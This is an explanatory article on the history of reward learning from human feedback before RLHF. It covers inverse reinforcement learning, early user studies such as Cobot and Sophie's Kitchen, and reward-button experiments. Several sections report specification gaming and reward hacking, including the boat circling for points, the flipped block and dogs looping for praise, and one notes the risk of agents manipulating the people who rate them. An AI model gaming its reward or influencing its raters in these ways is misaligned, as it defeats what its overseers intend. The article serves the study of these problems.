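# Learning rewards from people before RLHF, and what became of its proposed successors

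## Why machines were taught goals by people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training artificial intelligence systems on people's judgements of what the systems do. A person looks at some behaviour, such as a robot's movement or a chatbot's answer, and rates it or picks the better of two. Training then makes the kind of behaviour that people preferred more likely. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, released in November 2022. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the name to papers from 2021 and 2022, but the work it lists on learning from rewards given by people goes back to 2001. Researchers took up the idea because the usual way of giving a machine a goal, writing it as a formula, kept producing machines that satisfied the formula without doing what people intended.

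### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, or *agent*, is in some situation, its *state*, and takes an *action*. The action leads to a new state and a numerical *reward*.

A robot moves around a floor of six squares, in two rows of three. It starts at the bottom left, and its charger is at the bottom right. On the square between them is a rug that the robot's wheels would dirty. The state is the square the robot is on, and the actions are moves of one square up, down, left or right. An engineer writes a *reward function*, the rule that assigns a number to each move: +10 for reaching the charger, which ends the trip, −3 for rolling onto the rug, and 0 for everything else. The robot chooses its moves by a separate rule, its *policy*, and training searches for the policy that collects the largest total reward.

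That total usually counts later rewards for less. A *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 written γ, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the straight route gives −3 at once and +10 a step later, for a total of −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6. The route along the top row takes four moves and gives +10 only on the last, for a total of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, so the best policy is to avoid the rug. With γ = 0.5, the totals are 2 and 1.25, and the best policy is to drive straight over it. The best policy changes even though the rewards do not, so the discount factor is part of the goal, although engineers often treat it as a technical setting.

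Three more quantities describe how well the agent is doing. The *value* of a state (V) is the discounted total the agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy. The *action-value* (Q) is the total it can expect if it first takes a particular action and then follows its policy. The difference between them is the *advantage*, A = Q − V. OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, an introductory text, explains the advantage as how much better an action is than the policy's choices on average.

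Suppose γ = 0.9 and the robot currently drives straight over the rug, though it would go round if it were in the top row. The value of its starting square is 6. Moving up has an action-value of 7.29, so its advantage is 7.29 − 6 = 1.29. Once the robot has learned to go round, the value of the starting square rises to 7.29 and the advantage of moving up falls to 0, although its action-value hasn't changed. Rolling onto the rug now has an advantage of 6 − 7.29 = −1.29. A teacher who praises improvement and stops once the pupil has mastered the move is giving something close to an advantage, while one who marks every move on a fixed scale is giving something closer to an action-value. The designers of early teaching algorithms disagreed about which kind of feedback people actually give.

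### How hand-written rewards go wrong

The three numbers that were enough for the robot and the rug would not be enough in a large building, where a robot that starts out moving at random might wander for days before it reached the charger and earned any reward. Engineers commonly deal with this by *reward shaping*, which means adding small rewards for progress along the way. Suppose the engineer adds +4 for every move that brings the robot nearer to the charger. The trip round the rug is now worth about 17.0. But the robot can move up, away from the charger, without penalty, then move back down for +4, and repeat this forever. That is worth about 18.9, more than the trip, so the best policy under the new reward function never reaches the charger.

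*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the general rule that a shaping reward can change the best policy unless it is "potential-based". Roughly, this means that an agent must lose as much reward for moving away from the goal as it gained for moving closer. The rule keeps the shaping reward from changing the best policy, but it doesn't help if the main reward is wrong.

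The best-known case of a reward that went wrong comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. Their team trained agents on CoastRunners, a video game in which boats race around a course. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for getting ahead. The team used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

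The learning algorithm had worked correctly, since it had found a way to a very high score. Researchers call such behaviour *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*, and Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind had collected around 60 examples by 2020. One example shows why a faulty reward is hard to fix by adding conditions. A robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead. A better rule would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Each condition is obvious once an agent has exploited its absence. Krakovna and her colleagues also point out that exact specification matters more as algorithms improve, because a strong learner can find an intricate loophole that a weak one would have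 missed.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical result behind the anecdotes. It calls a proxy reward, which the agent is trained on, and the true reward, which its designers care about, "unhackable" if no change of policy that raises the expected total of the proxy can lower the expected total of the true reward. When all policies are considered, including those that choose among actions at random in any proportions, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward gives the agent nothing to learn. This is because an agent free to mix its actions can almost always shift the mixture slightly so that one total rises and the other falls. The theorem proves that a harmful shift exists, but not that training would ever make it. For a finite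 set of policies, useful unhackable pairs always exist.

### What people can give instead

People can often recognize a good result more easily than they can define one in advance. A spectator who couldn't program could have told the CoastRunners agent that it was doing badly. Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling, and that demonstrations would also have worked, since nearly everyone who plays the game tries to complete the course.

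Demonstrations and ratings are two of the four main kinds of human input that can replace a hand-written reward. The example of the robot and the rug can illustrate all four.

| Input | What the person does | What the robot can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Steers the robot round the rug to the charger | The rug is bad and the charger is good, since the person could have crossed the one or stopped short of the other |
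| Praise and blame | Presses a "good" button as the robot moves up, or a "bad" button as it rolls onto the rug | That move was good or bad; which move would have been best remains open |
| Comparison | Watches one trip over the rug and one round it, and picks the second | The rug is bad; nothing about the charger, because both trips end there |
| Correction | Pushes the robot aside as it heads for the rug | The rug is bad; nothing about the charger, because the corrected trip ends there as well |

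The inferences about demonstrations, comparisons and corrections follow *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), which works through a similar grid with a rug and a goal. The paper treats every kind of input as a choice from a set of options. The person is more likely to pick options with a higher reward, so the robot can infer the reward from the choice. In a comparison the set is the two trips shown, and in a demonstration it is every trip the person could have driven. Praise means that the robot's trip was at least as good as the one the person expected, and blame means the reverse.

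The same scheme covers signals that nobody intends as lessons. A person who hits the off switch preferred a stationary robot to whatever it was about to do, and a row of aligned shoes by the door is evidence that someone cares about tidiness. But the scheme depends on knowing what options the person had, and the robot usually has to guess them. If a person walked around a rug because a chair blocked the way to it, a robot that overlooked the chair will wrongly conclude that the person didn't want to step on the rug.

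Demonstrations are in one sense the richest of the four inputs, since in the grid of Jeon and colleagues a single demonstration rules out more candidate reward functions than a single comparison. But Kaufmann and colleagues list several reasons for preferring feedback on the agent's own behaviour. Demonstrations require someone who can perform the task well, and an agent that learns from them has trouble doing better than its teacher. People often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. A fast driver, for example, may well prefer a cautious self-driving car. Many different rewards also fit the same demonstration. With γ = 0.9, any penalty above 1.71 for touching the rug makes the way round the best route, so a robot cannot infer from a perfect trip whether the penalty is just above 1.71 or far higher. The difference matters when the only way round is much longer.

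*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons leave strictly less doubt about the reward than demonstrations or corrections do, because a comparison can rank any two trips. A demonstration only ranks the trip shown above other trips from the same starting point, and a correction only ranks the improved trip above the robot's own, again from the same start. This does not contradict the result from the grid, because the proof concerns what each kind of input could reveal in total and the grid concerns what one piece of it reveals. A person may have to make a great many comparisons to gain this advantage.

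Researchers devised these categories for robots, but they are still in use. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025), a survey of agents built on large language models, sorts human feedback into evaluation, correction, guidance (which includes demonstrations) and implicit signals. It also describes a trade-off that applies to the robot too. An overall rating is easy to give but doesn't show which part of the behaviour was at fault, while detailed corrections teach more but take more effort.

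### RLHF in outline

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides modern RLHF into three steps. First, people look at samples of the system's behaviour and record their judgements, often by choosing the better of two. Second, engineers fit a *reward model*, a program that assigns a number to a piece of behaviour, so that its numbers match the recorded judgements as closely as possible. Third, reinforcement learning trains the policy to score well on the reward model, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the policy's starting point. Developers can then collect judgements on the new behaviour and repeat the process. With a reward model, people don't have to watch all of the very large number of trials the learner needs. The reward model is also a proxy, and an agent can exploit its errors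 just as the boat exploited the score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) now counts RLHF as one part of the "post-training" of language models, alongside training on example answers and training on tasks whose answers a program can check.

### Four groups of researchers

Four research communities worked on teaching machines through human judgement, with different aims. Roboticists wanted robots that ordinary people could teach. The owner of a household robot will want things that no manufacturer foresaw and will not write a reward function to express them, so the robot should learn from what the owner can easily do, such as demonstrating a task or giving praise or scolding. By this standard, a good method takes little of the teacher's time and does not require an engineer.

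Researchers in human-computer interaction approached the same situation from the user's side. They wanted interfaces that suit how people behave, so they had to find out how people use a button that rewards a machine. If users press it in ways the algorithm was not designed to handle, an interface designer will conclude that the algorithm or the button needs to change.

Machine ethics, a field shared by philosophers and computer scientists, aimed to build machines that act rightly. Moral rules are at least as hard to write out in full as the rules for stacking two blocks, which makes learning from human judgements attractive. But because people disagree about right and wrong, somebody must decide whose judgements the machine should learn, a question that rarely comes up with simple physical tasks.

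AI safety researchers were thinking about systems more capable than any that existed when they began. They worried that teaching by judgement might stop working once an agent's behaviour became too complicated for people to assess, or once the agent could raise its reward by influencing the people who gave it. A household robot that learned slowly would be a disappointing product, but these researchers were worried about agents that would learn very well how to win approval. Kaufmann and colleagues report that researchers still dispute how far RLHF can solve these problems.

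## 1998 to 2008: inferring a reward from demonstrations

A robot that only copies its owner's route round a rug cannot adjust the route if someone moves the rug. If it could work out why the owner took that route, it could plan a new one. In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed this as a general problem. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ramachandran and Amir, gives his definition: determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. This is called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) because it looks for the reward function behind a policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy.

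*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, traces the problem to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover the costs it was minimising. Russell and Andrew Ng brought the problem into machine learning in 2000. According to the 2026 review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they wanted both to model how people and animals learn and to obtain reward functions for building capable agents.

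### When a reward explains a behaviour

Ng and Russell attached rewards to states, so that a reward function R is a list with one number per state. Let P be the table of probabilities that the demonstrated actions lead from each state to each other state, and let Pₐ be the same table for some other action a. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field from 2018, gives their condition for the demonstrated policy to be optimal:

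(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every other action a and in every state.

Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP)⁻¹R is the value of each state under the demonstrated policy. So the condition requires the demonstrated action to lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

The robot's floor example again has γ = 0.9, a charger worth +10 and an unknown penalty p for the rug. From the bottom-left square, the owner steers up to a square worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. Moving right would lead to the rug, which is worth 9 − p. Steering up is at least as good as moving right only if 7.29 ≥ 9 − p, so the minimum penalty is 1.71, as before.

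If the reward is zero everywhere, every state is worth zero and every comparison between actions becomes 0 ≥ 0. No action is better than any other, so every policy is optimal and the zero reward is consistent with any behaviour.

Ng and Russell dealt with this by adding their own preferences. They looked for a reward that met the condition and made the demonstrated action much better than the next best, while keeping the reward values small and mostly zero. Standard optimisation software can find such a reward quickly, but the preferences used to choose it are not evidence about what the demonstrator wanted.

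### Choosing among the candidates

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can do about as well as an expert without identifying the expert's true reward. They described each state by *features*, such as the lane a car is in or whether it has just hit another car, and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of these features. A policy's *feature expectations*, μ, are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average. Its expected total reward is then w·μ, where w is the list of weights. If the learner's feature expectations are within a small distance ε of the expert's, its expected total reward is also within ε of the expert's. This holds for any weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, so the learner doesn't need to know which weights the expert had.

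Their algorithm starts with a random policy. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the policies found so far. It repeats these steps until no weights give the expert a margin above ε.

Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm in a highway simulator, where the car always travelled faster than the traffic and could change lanes or leave the road. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. After 30 rounds, they looked through the resulting policies and picked one for each style.

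| Style demonstrated | Share of time in collision: demonstrator | Share of time in collision: learner | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | +0.2340 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars in the right lane | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | +0.1079 |
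| Middle lane, ignoring all other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | +0.0094 |

The drivers in the last two rows collided equally often, but the learned weight on collisions is about eleven times larger for the one who was trying to hit cars. In this case, the algorithm separated a goal from a side effect. Abbeel and Ng don't guarantee that it always will, since their proof covers performance and not the weights, and they had no true reward to check the weights against.

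In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir kept all the candidate rewards and gave each a probability. The observer starts with a *prior*, the set of probabilities it assigns before seeing any behaviour. It then updates the prior, assuming that an expert picks an action with probability proportional to exp(αQ). Q is the action-value under the candidate reward, and α measures how reliably the expert chooses well. Suppose a robot assigns equal probability to the rug carrying a penalty of 3 and to it carrying none, and α = 1. If the penalty is 3, the action-value is 7.29 for moving up and 6 for moving right, so the owner would move up 78 percent of the time. If there is no penalty, the action-values are 7.29 and 9, and the owner would move up only 15 percent of the time. Seeing the owner move up once raises the probability of the penalty from 50 to 84 percent.

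This also weakens the case for the all-zero reward. Under that reward the owner would choose at random, so it explains a purposeful route less well than a reward that makes the route attractive. Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's method is equivalent to choosing the single most probable reward under a prior that favours values near zero. This turned a tie-breaking rule into an explicit belief, which an engineer could replace.

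Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that many different mixtures of policies can match the same feature expectations. They chose the probability distribution over whole paths that matches the demonstrated features and is otherwise as uncommitted as possible. Where each action has a certain outcome, this gives

P(path) = exp(total reward of the path) / Z,

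where Z is the sum of the same exponentials over all possible paths. Equally good paths are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. A model that assigns probabilities action by action doesn't have this property. If three routes are equally good and two of them share a first turn, it gives those two 25 percent each and the third 50 percent.

The team tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They described the roads by 22 features, such as speed limits and types of turn, fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted routes for the other 7,403. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the one the driver took, compared with 77.7 percent for the best action-by-action version and 72.4 percent for predicting the fastest route. Most of the improvement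 over the fastest route therefore came from learning drivers' preferences, which the action-by-action version also did, and the new formula added only 1.1 percentage points. Good predictions also cannot show whether drivers took a road because it suited them or out of habit.

### Planner and reward

All of these methods assume that people pursue their goals well, apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, the rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases and limits. An observer can learn only the resulting policy, p(R), from behaviour, and many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same policy.

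Suppose an owner always walks round the rug and never over it. At least three pairs fit.

| Reading of the owner | Reward for going round | Reward for crossing | Planner | What a helpful robot would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward | Keep the owner off the rug |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Steer the owner onto the rug |
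| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Goes round, whatever the reward | Nothing in particular |

All three predict every step the owner takes, so watching longer won't help distinguish them. Any other reward function can fit the behaviour equally well, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces what was observed. Seeing a rational agent in enough different environments reduces ordinary ambiguity about its rewards, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the ambiguity that comes from not knowing how the agent plans.

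When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner-reward pair. Any pair that fits can generate the person's policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. Given the policy, a few lines of code can reward whatever the person does, penalise it and reverse the planner, or ignore rewards altogether, so all three readings in the table are close to the simplest possible. Reversing both the planner and the reward in the true pair also gives a pair of almost the same length, with exactly the opposite goals.

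The remaining step is the conjecture that the true pair is much more complicated than these. An accurate account of a person has to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what they will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Very little of this follows from the behaviour alone. The argument also needs a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could invent one that gives the true pair a very short name. Even without the conjecture, we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's goals from the opposite goals.

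People nevertheless guess each other's wishes every day, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. A machine would need some of these assumptions and couldn't learn them from observation alone.

### Replies and newer results

One reply is to build known biases into the planner. Most IRL assumes a fixed discount factor, but experiments suggest that people give extra weight to the immediate present. If someone keeps planning to save but keeps spending on payday, a model that allows only random slips will infer that they don't care about saving. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews attempts to account for such biases. Owain Evans and colleagues modelled this kind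 of impatience in 2016. Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that wrong models of human behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the model improves. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data in 2019 but ran into serious practical difficulties. This work reduces the problem, but does so by adding the kind of assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann said were necessary.

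Another reply is to use several kinds of evidence, which helps once the observer assumes that people are roughly honest in at least one of the ways they express themselves. That assumption is modest and probably good, but it cannot be inferred from the data. If an owner walks round the rug and also says "I hate dirty rugs", the anti-rational reading still fits, because speech is behaviour too, and a planner that reversed everything would make the owner say the opposite of the truth.

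Most recent mathematics grants that people are noisily rational and asks how much doubt remains. In 2021 Cao and colleagues gave an exact answer for agents that choose actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where λ sets the amount of randomness. The rewards that fit a policy π are all those of the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where s′ is the next state, E is an average over where the action may lead, and v can assign any number to each state. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, and n remain free. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) identifies this freedom with potential-based shaping, and no amount of data from the same environment removes it. The bonuses that an engineer can add without changing an agent's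 behaviour are also the ones an observer can't detect.

Observing behaviour under different circumstances can remove most of the doubt about the reward. Suppose two perfectly rational owners have the same rewards, including +10 for the charger. One has γ = 0.9 and goes round the rug, so the penalty is at least 1.71. The other has γ = 0.5 and drives over it, so the penalty is at most 3.75. For noisily rational agents, Cao and colleagues proved that behaviour under two discount factors, or in two environments, can determine the whole reward up to an added constant if the two differ enough in their effects.

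*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the person already knows what to do. For instance, a film service may be watching someone who is still discovering which genres they like. If the service knows only that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks to zero, it can learn which choice is best, but provably not how much better it is than the others. If the person instead settles into choosing with probability proportional to exp(β × reward), with β known, the service can recover the rewards up to a constant. The person's continuing mistakes then show how much the rewards differ, because people make large mistakes less often than small ones.

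### Why language models took another route

Language models learn from demonstrations, but mostly without inferring a reward. Developers collect good answers and train a model to reproduce them, which is called *supervised fine-tuning*. Inferring a reward first takes much more computation. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) reports successes such as helicopter aerobatics, but notes that most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms must solve a complete reinforcement learning problem each time they revise the reward. Comparisons, which don't require a skilled demonstrator, became the usual source of learned rewards. The computation and the need for experts probably explain most of the move away from inferring rewards from demonstrations. The theoretical ambiguity matters less to a developer who only wants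 good answers.

Interest returned in 2025, when developers were training models to reason at length. They usually rewarded a model when a program confirmed its final answer, but many tasks have no such program. A model can instead be trained to copy experts' reasoning, but if it strays from the examples, it ends up in situations they don't cover. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that learns from experts' worked solutions how to score reasoning. On mathematical, general and medical questions, training with the learned reward beat supervised fine-tuning in most settings. Using the reward to choose among a model's answers raised accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points.

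Later methods need only experts' answers, without their written reasoning. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a critic learns to tell experts' answers from the model's while the model learns to produce answers that pass for an expert's. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (October 2026), the only reward is a judge model's estimate of the probability that an answer is a reference answer. All three methods use the inferred reward to imitate experts. As Skalse and Abate point out, a reward used for imitation doesn't have to match what the demonstrator wanted, so these methods can succeed without answering Armstrong and Mindermann's objection.

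## 2000 to 2008: what people do with a reward button

Inferring a reward from demonstrations takes a skilled demonstrator and a lot of computation. Asking people to give the reward themselves seems to avoid both. An engineer can take an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and replace its hand-written reward function with a button, so that each press counts as reward. This works as intended only if people behave like a reward function, giving the same amount for the same behaviour every time and always for what the agent has just done. Two early studies let ordinary users and volunteers reward a learning program, and people in both studies did not behave this way.

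### Cobot

LambdaMOO is a text-based virtual world, founded in 1990, whose users move between rooms, talk, and type verbs such as "hug" to act on one another. In September 1999, a program called Cobot joined it. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public room that usually held five to twenty people, and answered questions about who interacted with whom. In May 2000, its designers let it act unprompted and learn from users' reactions, as Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe in *Cobot* (2001).

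Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, start a topic in one of four ways, comment on the mood of the room or introduce two users who had not met. It could also start one of two kinds of "roll call", a local word game in which users sign up to a statement, such as that they are tired of some celebrity. Any user could type "reward" or "punish" in response. The designers also counted a hug as a weak reward and a spank as a weak punishment. Cobot credited all feedback to its latest unprompted action, even when a user meant to reward a good answer to a question. Between May and October it took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 feedback events from 254 users, or about one event for every 20 actions.

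These users wanted different things. If one rewarded every roll call and punished every remark about politics, and another did the reverse, a single running total would put both actions at zero, as if neither user had responded. Shelton (2000), in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that in general, merging several sources of reward into one number can lose vital information. Cobot therefore learned a separate value function for each user, which estimated how much reward that person would give each action. When it acted, it mixed the policies it had learned for the users in the room.

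Isbell and colleagues gave three reasons for this design. First, users had different personalities, and with separate value functions Cobot did not have to learn that it mattered who was present. Second, feedback was scarce, at fewer than 700 events a month, and users would lose interest if their training had no visible effect. Treating the presence or absence of some 250 people as part of each situation would have created an enormous number of possible situations and slowed learning. Third, the designers expected a few users to do much of the training and did not want them to decide how Cobot behaved towards everyone else.

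As the designers expected, most users gave little feedback. Of the 254 users, 218 gave 20 or fewer feedback events and only 15 gave 50 or more. One of these "parents", as the designers called them, gave 594, nearly a fifth of the total. This was User M, who loved roll calls, and the policy Cobot learned for them chose roll calls 99 percent of the time. Another parent, User S, preferred comments on the mood of the room. Cobot shifted towards each parent's favourites when that person came in and returned to a more even mixture afterwards. For most users, it learned something close to random choice, because they had given too little feedback or had no steady preference.

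Cobot's average reward fell, whereas it usually rises when reinforcement learning is working. Isbell and colleagues argued that average reward was a poor measure of Cobot's success. Users got bored, and features that were exciting at first could become irritating, so the preferences Cobot was learning kept changing. User O, for example, especially disliked roll calls when there had already been several. Satisfied users also saw no need to keep rewarding behaviour that was already right. Users M and S both gave less feedback over time, although Cobot had learned what they liked.

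The logs partly support this explanation. Users gave less feedback overall, counting both rewards and punishments, whereas growing annoyance would probably have led them to punish more. But a silent user may be content, bored with Cobot or bored with training it. There is no way to tell which from the logs, and an algorithm that maximises reward records zero in all three cases.

*Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports that users competed to rise in Cobot's list of favourite playmates, which depended on how much they interacted with it. Some of the hugs that Cobot counted as rewards may have been given to climb the list rather than to show approval.

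### Sophie's Kitchen

Nobody could repeat the Cobot experiment, because it depended on who happened to be in LambdaMOO. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal studied the same question in a laboratory in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006). They asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a computer game, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Players could only use the mouse to send "feedback messages", which were numbers from −1 to 1, and could click on an object to show that a message was about it. They earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the task Sophie could do alone afterwards, and all but one taught it successfully.

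Sophie learned by *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of each action's value in each state. After every action, it moved that action's estimate 30 percent of the way towards the sum of the reward just received and 0.75 times the highest estimate for the next state. The update did not depend on which object the player had clicked.

However, the players often used those clicks to guide Sophie's next action. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing with it yet, so Thomaz and colleagues took the reward to mean "use this next". Suppose all the estimates are still zero, and Sophie has just turned to the shelf when a player sends +1 for the bowl. The estimate for turning to the shelf rises to 0.3, while the estimate for picking up the bowl, which the player was trying to encourage, stays at 0.

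In interviews, many players confirmed that they had been pointing to what Sophie should use next. Others said they had never understood what the object rewards meant, so confusion may explain some of the 15 cases. The game also encouraged pointing by letting people click on things. Many players stopped using object rewards once they noticed they had no special effect.

In a second paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) gave people a separate channel for guidance. The left mouse button still sent feedback, and the right button directed Sophie's attention to an object. If a player did so before Sophie acted, the algorithm tried to choose an action involving that object. In another user study, guidance significantly improved Sophie's learning on several measures.

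People also blame a learner for what it seems about to do. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* gives the examples of a child and a dog who have done no harm yet but provoke a sharp reaction because of what they seem to intend. It describes a learning algorithm, tested on a humanoid robot, that accepts feedback on intended actions as well as past ones, so that a robot can learn to avoid a disaster without causing it first.

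On average, 69.8 percent of the rewards a player gave Sophie were positive. Sophie's improvement can't fully explain this, because most players already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Some players thought Sophie would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues also suspected that blame felt useless to players, since a Q-learning agent doesn't visibly react to it. They planned a version in which Sophie would respond to blame by undoing the last action where possible. Players may also have given some positive rewards as guidance, to point Sophie to the right object. In 2008 Thomaz and Breazeal reported that people were less inclined to use rewards for encouragement when they had a separate button for it. The surplus of praise is a problem for algorithms that add up rewards, because an agent can then collect more reward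 by delaying than by finishing the task.

Thomaz and colleagues had read about Cobot's users and expected feedback to tail off during a session, but it became more frequent. Players gave 0.77 rewards per action on average, and by the third quarter of training many were giving about one reward for every action. Software errors interrupted four sessions, so some analyses cover only 13 people. Players said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping, even though Sophie did not react to it immediately.

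This conflicts less with the Cobot result than it seems to. Sophie's players had money at stake and could stop whenever they thought the training was complete, so their sessions ended at about the point where Cobot's satisfied users began to stop giving feedback. In both studies, how much reward people gave depended on what they thought the learner still needed. Some later algorithms take this into account.

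### Rewards as messages

Researchers in human-computer interaction were meanwhile bringing users into other kinds of machine learning. Traditionally, specialists collected the data and built the system with little input from its eventual users. In 2003 Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen proposed *interactive machine learning*, in which the user trains the system, looks at the result and corrects it in a rapid cycle. With their tool Crayons, a user could teach a program to find hands by painting over the hands in some pictures, then correct its mistakes by painting again.

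In *Power to the People* (2014), Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues reviewed this field and found that some systems still failed to account for their users. They argued that designers should involve users at every stage, first to see how people naturally interact with a learner, and later to refine the interface and choose among alternatives. The designers of Sophie's Kitchen had worked this way, watching people misuse the reward channel and then building a second one.

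*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015) directly tested what people expect a learner to make of a reward. A dog that gets a biscuit might just want more biscuits, or it might conclude that it has done the right thing. Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path into a house without entering the garden. The yard was a three-by-three grid. The path ran from the bottom left up to the top left and then right to the house, and the other four squares were garden. Participants judged every possible move, each made by a different dog, on a scale from a mild shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5) and praise (+0.5) to treats (+1).

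Suppose an owner praises each correct step, scolds each step into or within the garden, and praises the step out of it. A dog can go up twice and right once, then return to the start through the garden. It earns four praises and two scoldings, a net reward of +1, and can repeat the loop. Ho and colleagues call this a *positive cycle*, and other researchers call it a *positive circuit*. A dog that maximised reward, and cared enough about future reward, would keep circling and never enter the house.

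In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues found that participants' feedback made this loop worth +1.20 on average. Of the 39 participants, 36 rewarded at least one loop of this kind, and only one gave the pattern of feedback that a reward-maximising dog would need. Yet 35 of the 39 said that a dog would rather have two scoldings and four praises than nothing at all, so they had not overlooked the dog's point of view. The type of reward made little difference in a second experiment, where 36 of 40 people created such loops with shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and 35 of 40 did so with scolding and praise alone.

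People judging isolated moves might not notice a loop that would be obvious if they watched one dog walk round it. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 180 people to train a single dog for ten "game days". The dog ran one of six algorithms. Four of them maximised reward. The other two treated feedback as evidence about which policy the teacher had in mind, using Bayes' rule:

P(policy | feedback) ∝ P(policy) × P(feedback | policy).

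Suppose a learner that treats praise as evidence thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a move is right, and expects praise for 90 percent of right moves and 10 percent of wrong ones. Being praised once raises the probability to 90 percent, and being praised again raises it to almost 99 percent, so the learner has very little to learn from further praise. For a reward maximiser, however, the tenth reward is worth as much as the first.

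People taught all six kinds of dog to stay on the path, but only the dogs that treated feedback as evidence consistently learned to go into the house. The others kept collecting praise along the way. They could have learned the task, since simulated teachers who used rewards as incentives could train all six kinds. Human teachers did not reduce the praise that the reward-maximising dogs were exploiting, and even gave slightly more of it to the dogs that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it. Two further experiments, one with dogs that never made random moves and one with children in place of dogs, gave similar results.

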